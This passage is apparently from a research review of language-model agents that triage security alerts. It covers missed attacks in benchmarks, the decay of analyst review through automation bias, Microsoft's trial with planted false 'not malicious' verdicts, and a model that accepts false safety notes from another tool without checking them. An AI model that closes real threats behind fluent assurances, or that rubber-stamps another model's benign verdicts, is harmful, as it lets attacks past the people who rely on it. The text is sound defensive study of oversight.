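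The test was also easier than it appears from the results. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign ones. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught more attack alerts than AIDA, with no false alarms. That filter would probably fail on an ordinary website, where broken links can cause similar errors. On a second recording with more varied attacks, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms, but that is a small sample.

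Recall also doesn't measure how serious a miss is. Two kinds of website scan produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and an analyst who saw one of these alerts might well find the rest. AIDA missed only three of the 220. Of the other five, it missed all three for scans of network services and one of the two for an attacker gaining administrator rights.

### Fewer false alarms, fewer attacks

Canale counts whole attacks instead of alerts, so an attack is lost only if the model leaves it with no alerts. Even by this more forgiving measure, language models in the simulation lost 31% to 44% of the attacks they were given. They also removed 90% of the false positives, so a team that measured only the length of the alert queue would have considered this a success.

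Canale reduced the losses by limiting what the model could decide. A fixed rule sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only if its confidence was at least 0.9. With Gemini 4, the complete system kept 61% of all attacks over three simulated periods, with 5.8 false positives a day. Four-fifths of the attacks it detected reached analysts regardless of the model's answer, and the model wrongly closed none of the 25 it decided. Over three new simulated periods, the system kept 57% of attacks and the model wrongly closed four. The system detected only 17% of attacks of types absent from tuning. These results are best cases because the simulated network logged everything.

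*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) also divides triage among several agents, using investigations from real companies. One agent matches the alert to a workflow, such as an unusual login or a new user account. Others query the company's records, and a final agent writes the report. If any workflow calls for escalation, the alert goes to an analyst.

| System | F1 for alerts that need action | Reported false positive rate | Median time per alert |
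|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with tools | 0.66 | 24.9% | 44.6 seconds |
| CORTEX | 0.78 | 14.2% | 152.4 seconds |

The gain in F1 is consistent with AIDA's results, although the two systems worked on different alerts. The false positive rate is harder to interpret because Wei and colleagues define it using wrong predictions that an alert needs no action. Taken literally, this definition would measure real threats closed rather than false alarms. They list recall among their measures but leave it out of their results table, so it isn't clear how many threats CORTEX closed.

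### When the right answer changes

An alert can need escalation one week and not the next. If a company's computer contacts an address known to belong to attackers, an analyst would escalate the alert. Once the company's firewall blocks that address, the analyst may reasonably close the next alert about it. A detector that learned from the earlier decision would now be wrong, even though the address is still just as malicious.

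*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) studied alert triage in the security operations centre of a large company. It judged verdicts against the analysts' everyday decisions, which reflect the company's priorities and tolerance for risk. An agent followed written triage instructions, and a language model revised those instructions after reviewing the agent's mistakes on 100 past alerts. REFINE accepted a revision only if the agent missed none of the threats in those alerts. If no revision passed, people would handle all the alerts.

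The researchers then tested the instructions on 150 later alerts from each of four types. The table shows the results for alerts about stolen login credentials, averaged over three runs. GEPA and ACE are general methods for improving a model's instructions.

| Method | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Model without triage instructions | 54.7% | 82.7% |
| GEPA | 87.3% | 49.0% |
| ACE | 81.7% | 91.7% |
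| REFINE | 53.7% | 100% |

GEPA had the highest accuracy but missed half of the threats. Closing every alert would have given the same accuracy, because 131 of the 150 were benign. REFINE had the lowest accuracy, yet it closed nearly half of the benign alerts without missing any of the 19 threats.

REFINE had been 90.7% accurate on such alerts in the earlier set. Its accuracy fell because the company's software had changed. In the later period, 87.7% of benign alerts came from programs absent from the earlier alerts, such as new security tools and applications. REFINE correctly dismissed 87.5% of the benign alerts involving familiar programs but only 47.4% of those involving new ones. It escalated the rest, so the change made more work for analysts but did not hide an attack.

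The safeguard did not always work. On alerts about programs running on employees' computers, recall fell from 100% on the past alerts to 80.7% on the later ones, so the agent missed about 12 of 60 threats. Chen and colleagues therefore propose checking a sample of the alerts that the agent closes and rewriting the instructions as soon as a missed threat turns up. They draw each new set of examples only from recent alerts, because keeping old decisions would preserve outdated criteria.

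### What live deployments have measured

The most detailed account from an operator in 2026 comes from Elastic, which also sells the software it used. Musquez (2026), in *Inside Elastic's agentic SOC*, reports that the agents' verdicts at first matched the analysts' in about 60% of cases. Analysts stopped reading the summaries because reading a wrong one took longer than investigating the case themselves. Agreement rose to 92% after the team kept the same model but gave the agents instructions for each detection rule, information about the user's job and the outcomes of similar cases from the previous 30 days.

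That 92% does not show how many attacks the agents missed. Musquez describes a rule whose last 50 alerts included 48 false positives. On that rule, an agent that always answered "false positive" would match the analysts 96% of the time. Analysts also see the agents' verdict before they decide and can accept it with one click, which may further increase agreement.

Elastic also reports cutting investigations from 30 minutes to under three. Its system closes some alerts using simple database queries, and others when an agent is highly confident they are false positives. In a newer product, Elastic keeps automatic closing off until the customer enables it.

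Other published results also mostly concern time and workload:

- In simulated scenarios, analysts who used one vendor's product, Dropzone AI, finished 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate than analysts without it, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025).
- In a university thesis, Zane tested an agent system on 60 real alerts. Investigations took 233 seconds on average, and fixed rules resolved 15% of the cases without a language model.
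- A customer quoted by the vendor Stellar Cyber says its product closes 64% of false positives.
- In Prophet Security's survey, 72% of teams using AI had cut investigation time by at least a quarter, but 46% of teams that built their own AI tools had scrapped or replaced them.

Most teams still limit what the software can do alone. Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained*, another vendor's page, cites a 2026 survey in which 57% of teams using AI required a person to review every verdict.

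No operator appears to have published how many real attacks such a system closed in live use. Counting them takes a lot of work because analysts have to reinvestigate closed alerts. If a system closes 5,000 alerts a month and analysts recheck 300 at random without finding an attack, as many as 50 attacks could still be among the 5,000, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to about five, they would have to recheck roughly 2,250 alerts, again finding none, which is nearly half of the work the system was supposed to save.

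## How analysts come to rely on wrong verdicts

Many teams guard against wrong verdicts by having a person review them, which works only if the reviewer notices the mistakes. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a tool's output instead of checking it. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by blocking a harmless supplier's domain. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the tool didn't flag it. A false "benign" verdict can cause both, because an analyst who accepts it follows wrong advice and misses an attack.

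Researchers have studied over-reliance on automation in aviation, medicine and the military for decades. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review that attributes it to people paying less attention where a machine seems to have done the work. The opposite mistake, called disuse, is ignoring good advice, often after too many false alarms. Elastic's analysts did something similar when they stopped reading their agents' summaries.

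### When Microsoft planted wrong verdicts

There is little controlled evidence on what security analysts do with a wrong verdict. The most direct test is *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), Microsoft's study of its own Security Copilot Phishing Triage Agent. In it, 167 outside analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported.

One group of 56 people saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, with the emails it had flagged at the front of the queue. Another 59 got the emails in the agent's order but did not see its verdicts. A control group of 52 got the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.

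The agent had made no mistakes on the trial's emails, so Bono created some. For a phishing email that impersonated Microsoft 365, Bono changed the verdict to "not malicious" and attached the explanation from a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Each queue contained one false "not malicious" verdict and one false "malicious" verdict. The table shows how often analysts misjudged the emails.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts wrong, shown the verdict | Analysts wrong, control group |
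|---|---|---|
| Correct "malicious" | 12% | 18% |
| Correct "not malicious" | 14% | 35% |
| False "malicious" | 54% | 48% |
| False "not malicious" | 46% | 17% |

The false "not malicious" verdict nearly tripled the share of analysts who missed the phishing email, from about nine of 52 to 26 of 56. The instructions told these analysts that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were right about 95% of the time. This was true of every queue, but the analysts couldn't tell from it which of the 20 verdicts was wrong.

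The correct verdicts did help. Over those 20 emails, seeing the verdicts led each analyst to raise about four fewer false alarms but make about 0.3 more misses, or one extra miss for every 14 false alarms avoided. The extra misses outweigh the avoided false alarms if one miss is as harmful as 100 false blocks, as in the earlier abstention example.

Bono concludes that analysts do not accept "malicious" verdicts uncritically, because the 54% and 48% in the table do not differ significantly. But each analyst saw only one such email, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 13-point decrease in errors to a 25-point increase. The effect of the false "not malicious" verdict is clearer, but part of it may be because the email came late in the queue. Including the group that had the ordering without the verdicts could have separated the two causes, but the published comparison leaves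 it out.

Bono also argues that analysts need not review "not malicious" verdicts, since they mostly agree with them, and that the agent should close those emails automatically. But the analysts caught 54% of the planted misses, and automatic closing would have caught none.

Two earlier Microsoft studies provide less evidence about wrong advice. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) found that administrators with Security Copilot were about 35% more accurate and 30% faster, but these averages do not show how they performed when Copilot was wrong. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024) found that teams resolved incidents 30% faster three months after adopting Copilot, a result that was barely statistically significant. The faster resolution could reflect better work or less checking.

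### Explanations that are hard to check

A fluent explanation makes a verdict more believable even when it is wrong. The explanations in Bono's trial were convincing partly because the agent had written them for similar, legitimate emails.

An explanation is a better safeguard when checking it takes an analyst less effort than redoing the work. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance under that condition. The agent explained one "malicious" verdict by saying that a fake DocuSign notice linked to a domain that wasn't legitimate, and an analyst can check the link in seconds. It explained a "not malicious" verdict by saying that the analysis had found no evidence of phishing, which an analyst can confirm only by searching for the evidence again. This difference may partly explain why the false assurances did so much damage.

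*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four kinds of explanation for an AI recommendation. Twelve analysts and 12 graduate students each triaged 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind. One kind, the counterfactual explanation, described what would have changed the recommendation, such as the sender's address not being on a list of known threats.

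| Explanation | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Workload, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Confidence, with rationale on request | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

Participants worked fastest with the written rationale, but Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. The two more interactive designs did best, though the counterfactuals took the most effort. Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, did not report results separately for right and wrong recommendations, so the higher accuracy could come from following good advice more often, from catching bad advice, or both. The study's "trust calibration" score can't show which, because it comes from a questionnaire about how much participants trusted the system.

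### What practitioners fear and what they do

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people from 17 organisations: seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers or security chiefs, and three red teamers, who test defences by attacking them. Nineteen were in the EU and six in the US, and all had used language models.

In almost every interview, participants gave over-reliance the highest risk rating, mainly because it could let an attack through. They blamed it on inexperience, time pressure, fatigue, growing familiarity with the tool, and a weaker sense of personal responsibility when a machine shares the decision. One manager predicted that after a run of good results, people "skip the review, because it's easier", and keep skipping it until the model is making the decisions, though no one approved the change.

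The interviewers asked participants to rate five risks, including over-reliance, and naming it may have made it more prominent. The ratings are also opinions about danger, not counts of mistakes. The closest evidence of behaviour is that a few participants admitted they did not always check a model's output.

Most participants wanted a person to verify outputs before they took effect, and some proposed a second human reviewer or a second model. A majority also wanted models to err towards false alarms, although high alarm volumes also cause missed attacks. Several proposed safeguards were rarely used. Almost everyone suggested giving the model relevant company records, but only one participant mentioned doing so, and nobody had fine-tuned a model.

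Some participants argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, while others thought that models help junior staff most. Studies that measured the effect of experience had mixed results. Rajhans saw more uncritical acceptance among novices, but in Bono's trial the least experienced analysts caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the phishing emails. Bono suggests this is because they triage such emails more often in their daily work.

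*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes how working analysts at first checked every suggestion from an assistant called CyberAlly, then intervened only when necessary as it proved accurate. The study treats this as a sensible growth in trust. It may well have been, but analysts who have stopped checking are less likely to notice if the assistant gets worse.

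*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes how security staff at a multinational company adopted language-model tools. Two doctoral students worked remotely in the company's security operations for six months. With 18 participants, they built tools for finding the causes of incidents, identifying the company's devices and writing database queries. The staff moved from scepticism to sustained use, which Hahn and colleagues credit to developing the tools together and revising them after feedback. The study is good evidence about how to get a tool accepted, but continued use doesn't show that people caught the tools' mistakes. The tools also supported investigations rather than replacing an analyst's verdict.

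Analysts may also use models less for verdicts than the interviews suggest. Thurner and colleagues cite a study of 3,090 queries from 45 analysts at one operations centre over ten months. In most queries, analysts asked for help understanding something, such as an unfamiliar command. Few queries concerned high-stakes decisions.

### Expert judgement of generated rules

Ten experts reviewed network-detection rules for Di Filippo and colleagues. They rejected most of the rules and had only neutral confidence in the ones they accepted. On a five-point scale, they rated the need for human involvement at 4.3 on average and their trust in automatic deployment at 2.0.

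The review was hard even for sceptical reviewers. For the simplest network, they rejected 70% of the rules and rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5. In the final scenario, which had a larger network, they accepted 60% but rated their confidence at 3.3. The later rules may have been better, but the reviewers may also have missed more flaws, since their comments often dealt with only part of a rule or of the network.

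Repairing a bad rule could also take as much work as writing one. Participants rated the effort at 4.25 out of 5 on average, and one said an engineer would have to research the vulnerability from the beginning before fixing the rule. Yet when asked who would be responsible if an approved rule missed an attack, most named the human reviewer.

### When a model trusts another tool

Replacing the human reviewer with a model does not remove the problem. Liu and Gao tested how vulnerability-detecting language models treat notes from a static-analysis tool, which examines code without running it. Some notes falsely stated that a vulnerable function contained a safety check or that a repaired function lacked one. Liu and Gao compared the results with those for true notes about the same operations.

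The share of vulnerable functions that DeepSeek's deepseek-chat caught fell from 75% to 64% with false assurances. Four of seven models in a follow-up test lost 13 to 19 percentage points. False warnings did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

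Its answers show the same difference. It disputed 80% of the false warnings but only 28% of the false assurances. When asked to verify each claim in a separate step, it refuted 79% of the claims in the false warnings and 76% in the false assurances. It could usually recognise a false assurance but often did not check.

This closely resembles Bono's trial, where a false "not malicious" verdict did clear damage and a false "malicious" one did not. The causes may differ, since models are not affected by fatigue or speed bonuses. Liu and Gao also wrote the false notes themselves and showed each function in isolation. Even so, the result is a warning for any pipeline where one model reviews another's benign verdicts.

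Better instructions did not reliably fix the problem. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on vulnerable functions with false assurances from 64% to 82% in the first test. On new functions, accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, which was not statistically significant. A separate step that checked each claim against the code and then showed the model which claims the code contradicted worked better. On 300 unseen pairs of functions, it raised accuracy with false assurances from 54% to 66%, but it required a second model call. For another model, qwen-plus, the gain was smaller and not significant.

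### Judging first and showing the evidence

An analyst who commits to a judgement before seeing the tool's verdict can't simply adopt that verdict. Liu and Gao cite research in which committing first reduced people's over-reliance on AI. When deepseek-chat decided before seeing the notes, its accuracy when given false assurances rose by only about 5 percentage points.

Bono's figures suggest that a team could hide the agent's verdict on each email until an analyst has judged it and still keep most of the productivity gain. In the main scenario, about 83% of the gain came from reviewing only the emails that the agent had flagged, and 17% from seeing its verdicts and explanations. But if analysts see only flagged emails, they can easily guess the verdict, and they never see the phishing that the agent has cleared. Judging first would do more good on a random sample of all emails.

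A milder remedy is to show the evidence before the conclusion. An interface could list every link in an email and where it leads before displaying "not malicious", so that the analyst can check the verdict without analysing the email from scratch. None of the analyst experiments described here tested this order. Rajhans's most successful design showed the confidence first and the reasons only on request, so the case for showing evidence first still rests on the more general finding about verdicts that are easy to check.

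### Displaying uncertainty

A calibrated probability is more useful than an overconfident one, but people may not make better decisions with it. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) tested support meant to help people adjust their trust in an AI. When the AI was overconfident, participants given this support accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often, and their accuracy did not improve significantly. The participants were not making security decisions.

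*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes showing analysts a calibrated probability, an uncertainty label and a recommendation based on how serious each kind of mistake would be. It reports a large improvement, but no analysts took part. The study used two conventional classifiers to score recorded network traffic, and fixed thresholds in place of human decisions.

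With an ordinary display, the simulated analyst escalated any alert scoring at least 0.5. With the proposed display, the threshold was 0.091, because the simulation weighted a miss ten times as heavily as a false alarm. For one classifier, misses fell from 27,400 to 77 and false alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007. These changes came from calibrating the scores and lowering the threshold, not from the display. The uncertainty label had no effect, because the alerts it sent to an analyst, those scoring between 0.45 and 0.55, were already above the 0.091 threshold.

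Chowdhury and Tanvir plan a study in which 25 students and 15 practitioners would triage the same alerts with three different displays. The study could show whether people follow the recommendation, which was only an assumption in the simulation.

### Auditing closed alerts

An analyst who wrongly closes an alert may never find out. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), which did not involve security analysts, people relied more on better assistants only when they learned the correct answers. Without that feedback, an assistant that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

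Auditing a random sample of closed alerts can supply the answers if the auditor doesn't see the earlier verdict and the results go back to the analysts. It can also find mistakes that are plain from the record. In Canale's simulation, models closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts whose evidence included events from an attack. These made up roughly a third or more of all the alerts the models closed, so an audit of even ten would probably have found one. Attacks are much rarer in live use, so an audit there needs far more cases.

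A team could get faster feedback by repeating Bono's experiment on its own analysts. It would add known phishing emails to the queue, label each one "not malicious" with a plausible explanation, and count how many the analysts catch. The planted emails would have to resemble the phishing emails the detector actually misses, or the team would learn only how well its analysts catch easy ones.
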